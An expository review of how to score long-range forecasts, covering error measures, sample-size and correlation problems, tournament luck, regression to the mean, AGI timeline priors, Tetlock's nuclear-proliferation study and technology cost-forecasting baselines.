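Measuring error in years favours people who predict early dates, because a prediction can be too early by at most the actual wait but too late by any amount. Suppose an event happens after ten years, and one person predicted it would take one year while another predicted 20. The one-year prediction missed by nine years and the 20-year prediction by ten, so the one-year prediction did slightly better by this measure, even though it was wrong by a factor of ten and the other by a factor of two.

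Errors in years and errors in ratio are both legitimate measures for median forecasts. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* states that scorers may stretch or compress the time scale in any way that keeps dates in order. For example, taking the logarithm of the wait turns errors in years into errors in ratio. Errors in years are better suited to planning a budget, while errors in ratio help show whether a forecaster understood the speed of progress.

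The CRPS can also rank people differently on the two scales. The log score can't, because changing the time scale multiplies everyone's probability density at the actual date by the same number, which leaves the gaps between their log scores unchanged. But the log score gives no credit for putting probability near the right date. The ordinary Brier score has the same problem when a question offers several date ranges, so Good Judgment Open uses a special rule for those questions that rewards near misses.

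### Choices to make in advance

Each of these choices can change who looks skilled, so a scorer should publish them before anyone knows the answers. Scoring the forecasts that stand on a few dates chosen in advance tests long-range judgement better than averaging over a question's lifetime. Metaculus calls this a spot score, and its designers considered ranking people by their forecasts a tenth of the way through each question. Under such a rule, people don't have to update constantly. Metaculus kept time-averaging for its main scores because it wants to give readers up-to-date forecasts.

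Scorers should also report each horizon separately, because long-range forecasts can have almost no effect on a combined score. *SocietyBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, gives a question that resolves d days ahead a weight of 1/(1 + 0.04d). A question 30 days ahead has a weight of 0.45, one a year ahead 0.06, and one ten years ahead less than 0.01.

The results for a given horizon should be held until its end date, because the early answers to questions with deadlines are mostly yes, which makes optimists look more accurate than they are. Metaculus therefore groups questions by their planned end date. Waiting until then to award points would also remove the reward for impatience that Hoga and Lehmann describe.

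For date questions, the scorer has to set a date range before forecasting starts, decide how to treat events outside it, and choose whether to measure errors in years or as ratios. The scorer also needs more than one baseline. The forecaster who was certain of 2040 missed by 10 years and so has a CRPS of 10 years, where lower is better. The uniform guess to 2065 scores 9.0 and the uniform guess to 2125 scores 28.6. A third baseline, a constant hazard rate with an average wait of 20 years, needs no end date and scores 6.2. The forecaster beats only the uniform guess to 2125, so reporting that comparison alone would give a misleading impression of skill.

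## How many resolved questions it takes to show skill

Luck affects a forecaster's score even if the scorer chooses a fair method in advance. Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 50% scores better than a perfect forecaster whenever the event happens. Luck averages out over many questions, but this takes more questions than most people expect, and long-range forecasters rarely have that many.

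### The power calculation

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one is truly better by 0.02 on the Brier score, where lower is better. For each question, subtract one forecaster's score from the other's. Call the standard deviation of these differences s. The average difference over n independent questions then has a standard error of s/√n. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, and accept a 5% chance of announcing a gap that doesn't exist. The number of questions they need is:

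- n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / gap)²

A result is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to reach that threshold, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. If the standard deviation s is 0.15 and the gap is 0.02, n is (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 21², or about 440 questions.

| True gap in Brier score | s = 0.10 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.25 |
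|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31 | 71 | 196 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 441 | 1,225 |
| 0.01 | 784 | 1,764 | 4,900 |

The value of s depends mostly on how far apart the two sets of forecasts are. In *Foresight Arena*, a test of AI forecasting programs against prediction-market prices, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) derive s as twice the gap between the two forecasts, times √(q(1 − q)), where q is the event's true probability. If q is 50%, s equals the gap between the forecasts, so an s of 0.15 describes two people who typically disagree by 15 percentage points. If one of them always states the true probability, the other's Brier score is worse by 0.15², or 0.0225, on average. A Brier score difference of 0.02 is therefore a large difference in skill. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov need only 348 questions to detect it, because they test only whether the program is better than the market, not whether it is worse.

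For a given gap in average score, it takes fewer questions to show a difference in skill between forecasters who mostly agree. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*, by Bosse, compared the two sites on 64 questions that both had asked. Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, where lower is better. The difference was significant, so s, the standard deviation of the per-question score differences, must have been below about 0.09. However, Bosse worked for Metaculus and did not choose the questions at random.

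Two improvements of about the same size can differ in statistical significance if one varies more from question to question. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether AI models forecast better after deliberating, using 202 questions. Deliberation improved the log score by 0.020 when all the models had the same information and by 0.022 when each had different information. Only the smaller improvement was significant, because the standard deviation of the per-question differences was 0.117 in the first case and 0.237 in the second.

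A forecaster who always states the true probability can still lose to a less accurate one over a small number of questions. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated such a forecaster against one who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, and the less accurate forecaster had the better log score in about 24% of 50-question contests. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculated that someone who is always 10 points off on evenly balanced questions has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

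FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to separate a good forecaster from a great one. Long-range records are far smaller. Metaculus, for example, has eight questions that had a forecast five years before the answer. If the per-question difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, those eight questions could reliably reveal only an average difference of about 0.15 or more, which is roughly the difference between always answering 50% and being an excellent forecaster.

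### Questions that depend on the same thing

The power calculation assumes that each question is a separate test, but technology questions often depend on the same cause. If AI progress is faster than expected, models will pass more exams, companies will spend more on chips and governments will pass more laws about AI. A forecaster who expected fast progress will then look good on all these questions because they were right about one thing.

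If every pair of score differences has a correlation of r, the effective sample size of n questions is:

- effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 1,000 questions with a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000/200.8, or about five.

| Questions | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 20 | 5 |

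The effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between questions, so asking more questions of the same kind soon stops helping. An effective sample size of 440 would require a correlation below 0.0023.

The correlation in this formula is between score differences, and it can be much lower than the correlation between outcomes. If one forecaster is higher than the other on some AI questions and lower on others, a surprise in the pace of progress helps each of them about equally. If one gives higher probabilities on every question, as is often the case in disagreements about AI timelines, the surprise helps the same forecaster on all of them.

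Adding questions on unrelated subjects helps show skill much more than adding questions on one subject. If 1,000 questions fall into 100 unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the effective sample size is 1,000/2.8, or about 357.

Metaculus proposed a simpler correction in 2024, while it was running a tournament for AI programs. It gives related questions less weight. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* uses the example of asking which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. The answers are related because many countries would confirm infections if the disease spread, and few would if it stayed contained. With the correction, three logically related questions count as 1.5 questions, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about six.

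The weights changed the rankings. One program rose from 13th to 6th, partly because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus admits that the weights are partly subjective and don't capture all of the correlation.

### Resampling whole groups

Bootstrapping estimates how much luck could have changed a result. An analyst with 60 questions draws 60 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average gap between the forecasters. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. Drawing questions one at a time treats them as independent, so the interval is too narrow if they are related. Clustered resampling instead draws whole groups of related questions.

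Suppose the 60 questions fall into six groups of ten, and one forecaster's lead is the same on every question within a group. The leads in the six groups are 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.03, which average 0.02. Resampling individual questions gives an interval for the average lead of roughly 0.01 to 0.03, which suggests a real difference. Resampling whole groups gives roughly −0.01 to 0.05, which includes zero. The second interval is right because the data contain only six independent tests.

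Resampling is unreliable when there are few groups of questions. Metaculus found that for a program with five weighted questions, ordinary resampling gave an interval of −4 to 10 points, while a standard t-test gave −115 to 130. Six groups would have the same problem, though less severely. If every question depends on the pace of AI progress, there is only one group and resampling can't estimate the uncertainty.

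### The dispute over Metaculus's AI questions

In 2023 Metaculus replied to a claim that its forecasts on yes/no questions about AI were "near chance". The claim relied on a Brier score of 0.237. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Metaculus objected that the 0.237 figure covered only a small part of its AI questions, and calculated new scores for all of its AI questions that had resolved.

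| | 64 yes/no questions (Brier) | 88 numerical and date questions (CRPS, scaled 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Algorithm | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 (always 50%) | 0.172 (uniform guess) |

Metaculus then simulated how far luck could move the score. It treated the average community prediction on each of the 64 questions as the true probability and repeatedly drew random outcomes. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than the real score of 0.207. A perfectly calibrated community with slightly bad luck would be expected to get such a score, so Metaculus argued that nobody could call its forecasts near chance.

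Good calibration alone doesn't show skill, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving the base rate every time. The simulation treated the 64 questions as independent, so it probably understated the role of luck.

A direct test of the community's 0.043 lead over 0.25 is less reassuring. If the typical forecast was around 25% or 75%, the average score over 64 questions has a standard error of about 0.03. The lead is then about one and a half standard errors, which is suggestive but could easily be luck.

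The baseline of 0.25 is also easy to beat. According to Bosse and colleagues, about 30% of Metaculus yes/no questions resolve yes. Always answering 30% would score about 0.21 on such questions, almost the same as the community's 0.207. But AI questions may have resolved yes more often than others, since Grilo's baseline, which used earlier results, scored 0.248 on them. Against 0.21, the community had almost no skill and the algorithm had a skill score of about 13%. Against 0.248, their skill scores were 17% and 27%.

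The same lead over 0.25 can also show more skill in one subject than in another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, prediction markets on sport beat the 50% forecast by about 0.04, while Metaculus's professional forecasters beat it by about 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. Sports leagues try to keep matches close, so even the best forecasters can't improve much on 50%. Some geopolitical questions are easy, so a lead of 0.04 on that subject is unimpressive.

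Metaculus had stronger evidence of skill on the 88 numerical and date questions. The community's error was 44% smaller than a uniform guess's, and resampling the questions gave less than a 0.1% chance that luck explained the gap. But a uniform guess does badly when the question's range is too wide, and the resampling again treated the questions as independent. The community was overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst, and the algorithm made this worse by pushing forecasts further towards the extremes.

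"Near chance" was too harsh for the numerical questions and unproven for the yes/no ones. The figures are from 2023, when few AI questions had resolved, so they are weak evidence of how well the site forecasts AI now.

### Why the winner is often not the best forecaster

Luck matters even more when many people compete. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 entrants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each entrant's forecasts missed the true probability by a fixed amount, from 0 for the best entrant to 30 percentage points for the worst, and were too high or too low at random. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the most accurate ones never won.

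The most accurate entrants give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate entrants do worse on average, but their scores vary much more, and there are many of them. Suppose every event has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster always gets a total Brier score of 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so they have around a 15% chance of beating 25. If 100 such people enter, about 15 will beat the perfect forecaster, and the luckiest will probably score below 24.

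Comparing two forecasters is a much safer way to judge skill than looking at who wins a tournament. In Aldous's simulations, entrants beat a rival about 75% of the time when their typical error was 5 points smaller, and about 90% of the time when it was 10 points smaller. When no entrant is very accurate, with typical errors from 15 to 45 points, the best forecasters are the most likely to win the tournament, though they win less often than most people would guess.

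Aldous assumed that entrants' errors were unrelated. People who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a real crowd has fewer independent chances to get lucky. He acknowledges this. His results better support the claim that winning a 100-question tournament is weak evidence of skill than the claim that the winner will usually rank 100th in skill.

The mathematician MacKay won his university department's forecasting tournament on the 2010 football World Cup, which had 64 matches, by 0.002 in average score. The runner-up had copied the bookmakers' odds. MacKay estimates that a winner needs a lead of about 0.02 before it is almost certain that they are the best forecaster, so he thinks he probably got lucky.

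Prizes for winning also reward exaggerated forecasts. *Competing in a Prediction Tournament* (den Rooijen, 2026) reports simulations in which accurate entrants won more often if they pushed their forecasts towards 0% or 100%, as long as their rivals didn't all do the same.

Related questions make a gamble even more attractive. Suppose 100 questions will all resolve yes if AI progress is fast and no if it isn't, and the chance of fast progress is 50%. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who says 90% each time scores 0.01 if progress is fast and 0.81 if it isn't. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time.

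*WOMAC* (2025) proposes scoring entrants against an estimate of each question's answer instead of the outcome. A model learns from the outcomes of the other questions how to combine the other entrants' forecasts into this estimate. This removes much of the luck from the scores. But an entrant who correctly disagrees with everyone else may lose points, which matters for technology forecasts because the crowd may be badly wrong.

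### The fall back towards the average

People with the best scores in one period usually do worse in the next, even if their skill hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe a score as a forecaster's true level plus an error. Those at the top of a ranking have, on average, had good luck as well as skill, and the luck doesn't carry over. If true levels vary as much as luck does, a group chosen for its high scores should fall about halfway back to the average in the next period.

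The main evidence that skill lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. Each year the project named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% kept that status the following year, with some regression to the mean. If rankings were pure luck, only about 2% would have kept it. Among all the project's forecasters, the correlation between accuracy in one year and accuracy in the next was 0.65.

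*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters did not regress to the mean for two years in a row. But they had also started working in elite teams, which may have made them more accurate and hidden any regression. A better test would put a random half of the top performers in teams and leave the others to work alone. Aldous also questions whether picking each year's top performers identifies ability as well as the project assumed.

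Past scores predict a forecaster's accuracy better as they accumulate. Himmelstein and colleagues studied two seasons of a later tournament, each lasting six to eight months. Tests of intelligence and other traits helped to predict accuracy when forecasters had few results, but past accuracy was the better predictor once they had more.

All of this evidence comes from geopolitical questions that resolved within months. It makes it likely that some people are reliably better at short-range forecasting, but doesn't show that they are better at forecasting technology a decade ahead. Metaculus says its method doesn't address whether the best forecasters on one-year questions deserve trust on 100-year questions.

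### How to report a short record

A short record should come with an interval that accounts for some of its questions being related. Bosse and colleagues report intervals even for a set of 1,499 questions. On a random 500 of them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.132 with GPT-5's research and forecasts on smaller related questions, and 0.141 without them (lower is better). It did better with them in 94.4% of resampled sets, just short of the 97.5% that a standard two-sided test requires.

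The second step is to shrink each score towards the group's average, which corrects in advance for regression to the mean. The weight on a forecaster's own score is the variance of true skill in the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to luck. Suppose the group's average Brier score is 0.20, true skill has a standard deviation of 0.02, and luck has a standard deviation of 0.2 on each question. Three forecasters answer independent questions of equal difficulty:

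| Questions answered | Raw score | Weight on own score | Shrunken score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.120 | 17% | 0.187 | 0.151–0.222 |
| 200 | 0.160 | 67% | 0.173 | 0.151–0.196 |
| 1,000 | 0.170 | 91% | 0.173 | 0.161–0.185 |

The forecaster with 20 questions has the best raw score but the worst score after shrinkage. The intervals overlap too much for the data to support any ranking of the three. Shrinkage requires an estimate of how much skill varies among forecasters, which is hard to get for long-range forecasters, so a scorer should show how the results change under different estimates.

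Scorers shouldn't publish a ranking that the data can't support. MacKay could place entrants in his department's tournaments only to within three to five places either way. After a student competition, the investment firm Bridgewater asked Metaculus how much the difference between 5th and 10th place meant, and Metaculus had no ready answer. Metaculus now recommends showing uncertainty intervals on leaderboards.

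Scorers who look for the best forecaster have to allow for the number of candidates. If someone tosses 100 fair coins five times each, about three will land heads every time. Metaculus planned to avoid this problem in its 2024 tournament by using one set of questions to choose the best AI programs and another to compare them with professional forecasters. Interim results showed the need for separate questions, as one program ranked 40th on the main leaderboard but first in direct comparisons with the professionals. The interval for its lead in those comparisons ran from −14 to 28 points.

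## Simple baselines and the forecasters tested against them

A long record can show that one forecaster is better than another, but both may still do worse than a simple baseline. The significance of beating a baseline depends on what information the baseline used and whether anyone could have written it down on the day of the forecast.

### From a coin flip to a fitted model

Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by an average of 10% a year for 30 years, and yearly changes typically differ from that average by about 10 percentage points. The question is whether the cost will halve within the next ten years. The table lists seven baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest.

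| Baseline | Information used | Chance of halving | Possible to write down at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 50% | Yes |
| Uniform spread | The question's range | 50% if the range runs from zero to today's cost, 25% if it runs to twice that | Yes, but the question writer picks the range |
| No change | Today's cost | 0% | Yes |
| Base rate | How often similar technologies halved in cost within a decade | 40%, if 40% of them did | Only from earlier cases |
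| Constant hazard rate | This cost has halved four times in 30 years | 74% | Yes, after choosing a start date |
| Trend extrapolation | The average yearly fall | 100%, because the trend leads to a 65% fall | Yes, from earlier data |
| Fitted statistical model | The average fall and the size of past departures from it | 83% | Yes, from earlier data |

The order is only rough. "No change" is a poor forecast for a cost that falls nearly every year, but it is hard to beat on rare events, as it was with Finley's tornado forecasts. Trend extrapolation gives a single path, so it answers any yes/no question with certainty, and one wrong answer would give it a log score of minus infinity. The fitted model allows for surprises like those of the past 30 years and gives a 17% chance that the cost won't halve.

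Hindsight can affect most of these baselines. A base rate taken from the scored questions themselves uses hindsight, and so does a baseline for which someone chose the similar technologies, or the stretch of a trend to extend, after the outcome was known.

### A constant hazard rate for AI

A hazard rate is hard to estimate for something that has never happened, because the average rate so far is zero. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) worked through this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

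His starting point was Laplace's rule of succession, which Grilo also used for his Metaculus baselines. The rule assumes that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, and that at the start every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). AI research began as a field in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, and the chance for 2021 was 1/66, or 1.5%. Each further failure lowers the chance slightly. The chance of getting through all 16 years to the end of 2036 without AGI is:

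- 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

That leaves a 16/81 chance of AGI by 2036, or about 20%.

Davidson thought this far too high, because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The rule's record supports his view. It would have given forecasts of 94%, 48%, 33% and 25% for the 16-year periods that began after 1956, 1972, 1988 and 2004. AGI arrived in none of them, so the rule's average Brier score is 0.32, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

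His solution was to start with a much lower chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance of success within the next k years is:

- k / (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central value for N was 300, which implies a 25% chance of success within the first century of research. That value gives 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by 2036. It would have scored about 0.002 on the four earlier periods, but that is no evidence in its favour, because Davidson chose it in 2021, after those periods had passed without AGI.

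Davidson based the value on comparisons with other hard problems. One used 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, after a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so he tried to adjust for that selection. The best data came from notable mathematical conjectures, of which about 1 in 170 was solved each year, but he considered them the least relevant. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the choice of comparisons greatly affects the result.

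### Start dates and units of trial

The start date can matter as much as the first-year chance. Davidson considered starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the human brain became affordable, and in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for each combination.

| Chance in the first year | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
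|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 4.1% | 20% | 43% |
| 1/100 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Under Laplace's rule, moving the start date changes the forecast tenfold. With a first-year chance of 1/1000, the start date hardly matters, because a few decades of failure are unsurprising when the work was expected to take centuries.

The choice of what counts as a trial raises a similar problem. Laplace's rule gives about 20% for 2036 whether each trial is a year or a month, but 71% if each trial is a year of work by one researcher. With many trials, the rule's answer is roughly the share of all trials up to 2036 that fall after 2020. For months, that share is 16 years out of 80. For years of work by one researcher, it is larger because the number of AI researchers was growing fast. The 71% figure implies that Davidson projected about 2.4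 times as much research between 2021 and 2036 as in the previous 64 years.

Lower first-trial chances reduce this effect but don't remove it. Davidson's central estimates were 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted growth in total research effort, and 15% when he counted growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI systems. He gave each version a starting weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate was 8%, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

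None of these versions use evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. If 2026 also ends without AGI, the probability of AGI in the following year under Laplace's rule will have fallen from 1/66 to 1/72, whether AI systems improved enormously in those six years or not at all. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out this evidence made the near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were far from AGI. As systems improve, leaving it out makes the probabilities too low.

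### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Tetlock and colleagues compared forecasters with two of the weaker baselines over 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1988 and 1997, their respondents estimated the chance that each listed country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the claim with a test explosion. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions.

The researchers chose the countries themselves. Each nuclear list had 21 entries: countries that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one, or could plausibly build a bomb, plus a single entry for terrorist groups. India and Israel were on the 1988 list because they had the bomb but had not declared it. For borders, the researchers chose 40 disputes and separatist movements that an attentive newspaper reader could imagine leading to a change. They left out places like Iceland and Fiji because, with all 200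 or so countries on the list, a forecast of "no change" would almost always be right.

Respondents counted as nuclear specialists if they had spent a good part of their career on the subject (4 of the 13 in 1988) or had written about it (11 of the 34 in 1997). Nine of the 34 counted as specialists on borders. Most people finished the nuclear questions in about an hour.

The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate column uses the actual frequency at each horizon, and "no change" means answering 0% every time.

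| Questions | Horizon | Share that resolved yes | No change | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
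| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nobody beat a forecast of "no change" on nuclear status over five years, because only one of the 42 forecasts came true in that time (Pakistan, on the 1997 list). At 25 years the nuclear specialists' error was about half that of the base rate, even though the base rate was calculated with hindsight. On borders, the gap between specialists and non-specialists was small enough to be due to chance. Their error at 25 years was only about an eighth lower than the base rate's, and this lead nearly disappears under the log score, where both groups averaged −0.51 and stating the base rate every time would have scored −0.53.

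### What the nuclear specialists got right

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, gives the average 25-year forecast of nuclear proliferation for each country. Specialists gave India 75%, North Korea 72% and Pakistan 71%, and all three later tested nuclear weapons. Non-specialists gave them between 51% and 54%. Specialists also gave lower probabilities than non-specialists to most of the countries that never declared a bomb, including Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%) and Iraq (37% against 49%). The specialists' largest error was on Iran, which they gave 52% and non-specialists gave 46%.

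Warning of proliferation more often would have made their forecasts more accurate for the three countries that proliferated, but it would also have produced more false alarms. When specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Most people who gave a substantial five-year risk raised it too little for 10 and 25 years, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the correct increase.

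Tetlock and colleagues tested whether the result depended on disputed or near-miss outcomes. Scoring Iran as a nuclear power slightly increased the specialists' lead. Scoring Iran, Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia all as nuclear powers made everyone's scores much worse, but the specialists kept most of their lead.

In 1997, specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and non-specialists put it at 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73, if someone had.

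### How much the 25-year study can support

The five nuclear forecasts that came true at 25 years involve only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists. Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists' lead was very unlikely to be luck (a probability below 0.1%), but their test treated 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as independent. Those combinations cover 23 countries and groups, and the forecasts for one country at 5, 10 and 25 years mostly come true or fail together. The effective sample size is therefore much smaller than 126, and the evidence for a lead is weaker than the test suggests.

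The baselines were also weak, since both give Sweden and Pakistan the same probability. A simple alternative rule would give 50% to every country with an active weapons programme or an undeclared bomb and 0% to all the others. Tetlock and colleagues name North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya as having had programmes, and India and Israel had undeclared bombs in 1988. That makes 12 forecasts of 50% among the 42, so the rule's Brier score at 25 years is 12 × 0.25 / 42 = 0.071. This is better than the hindsight base rate and slightly better than the non-specialists, but worse than the specialists. The rule benefits from some hindsight, since nobody proposed it in 1988. Still, much of the non-specialists' apparent skill may amount to knowing which countries had programmes.

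Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a short checklist might reproduce the specialists' forecasts. It would cover whether a country has an active programme, whether it feels its survival is at risk, whether allies could reassure it, and whether outside pressure or aid could persuade it to stop. Nobody has yet scored such a checklist on forecasts made in advance.

They acknowledge other faults in the study, which was a side project to Tetlock's research on shorter-range forecasts and had few respondents, a crude measure of expertise and little time for each answer. To offset bias in the choice of topics, they recommend that in any future study sceptics and believers in long-range forecasting take turns choosing questions, with each side trying to defeat the other.

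### How quickly cost forecasts go wrong

Technology costs allow a much tougher test, because decades of yearly data make a strong baseline possible. In a method called hindcasting, researchers fit a rule to the data up to some past year, forecast the later years and compare the forecasts with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared how well several rules predicted the costs of 62 technologies, each with between 10 and 39 years of data. One was a generalised form of Moore's law, originally an observation about computer chips, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936 and which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law predicted costs best, with Moore's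 law close behind.

The two rules perform alike because production tends to grow by a steady percentage each year, so a steady fall in cost per doubling of production is also a steady fall per year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a forecaster who beats both has not passed two independent tests.

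The test also gave Wright's law an advantage. The law predicts cost from the level of production, and the hindcasts used the actual later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Moore's law predicts cost from the date alone, so its slightly worse score may be a fairer guide to accuracy in real forecasts.

Every rule's errors grew with the forecast horizon. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the logarithm (base 10) of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, and found that its square root rose by about 0.025 for each additional year of horizon. A square root of 0.4, which is a miss by a factor of 1.4, would grow to 0.65 (a factor of 2.6) after ten more years and 0.9 (a factor of 6.5) after twenty. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents,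 and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained why errors grow like this. They treated the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. Let h be the horizon in years, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K the typical size of a yearly shock. Then:

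- expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The h term inside the last bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The h²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates at long horizons because a small error in the yearly rate repeats every year. The table shows the typical factor by which a forecast misses when K is 0.1, roughly the usual value for a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year.

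| Horizon | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 years | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 years | 4.1 | 1.8 |

Yearly cost changes in the real data were also correlated, so one bad year often followed another. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this correlation, which makes long-range errors larger. With it, they could give probabilities as well as a best guess. In one forecast, they estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

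### Selection inside the baselines

Technology data have selection effects too. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including crude oil, petrol, maize, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1980 could not have known which technologies to drop. The results therefore show how well trends continue for technologies that turned out to improve, which is an easier test than forecasting technologies that look promising. They found, however, that adding or removing technologies made little difference to their basic results.

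The long-range evidence is also thin. Fitting each trend to five years of data yields 8,212 test forecasts, but the number falls steeply at longer horizons. Forecasts made in successive years for the same technology also overlap almost completely, so the 53 technologies provide far fewer than 8,212 independent tests.

A more elaborate model can be a weaker baseline. Nagy and colleagues also tried a rule that combined Moore's law with Wright's. It fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on later data, which suggested it had fitted noise, so they dropped it from the comparison. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that defensible models using the same learning rate gave materially different cost projections. A researcher who tries several models and reports only the one that beat the experts has chosen the baseline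 by its result.

### Experts against cost models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) checked cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. It used experts' past forecasts and model forecasts made from past years with Wright's and Moore's laws. The models' middle estimates were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained those costs much more often.

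Both groups were too pessimistic about almost every technology. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes that affected the whole energy sector, such as government support and market pressure. The six technologies all became cheaper for related reasons, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests. They were also limited to technologies on which experts had been surveyed. The study is good evidence that experts gave ranges that were too narrow, but weaker evidence that models would forecast better than experts in a sector where costs stalled.

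Wiser, Rand and colleagues found that the cost of wind power also fell far more between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in 2015. When they surveyed experts again in 2020, the new cost forecasts for 2050 were 50% lower than the old ones. In a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for batteries in electric lorries, prices reached around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, battery packs had already fallen to that price by 2024.

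Experts are sometimes too optimistic about cost. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

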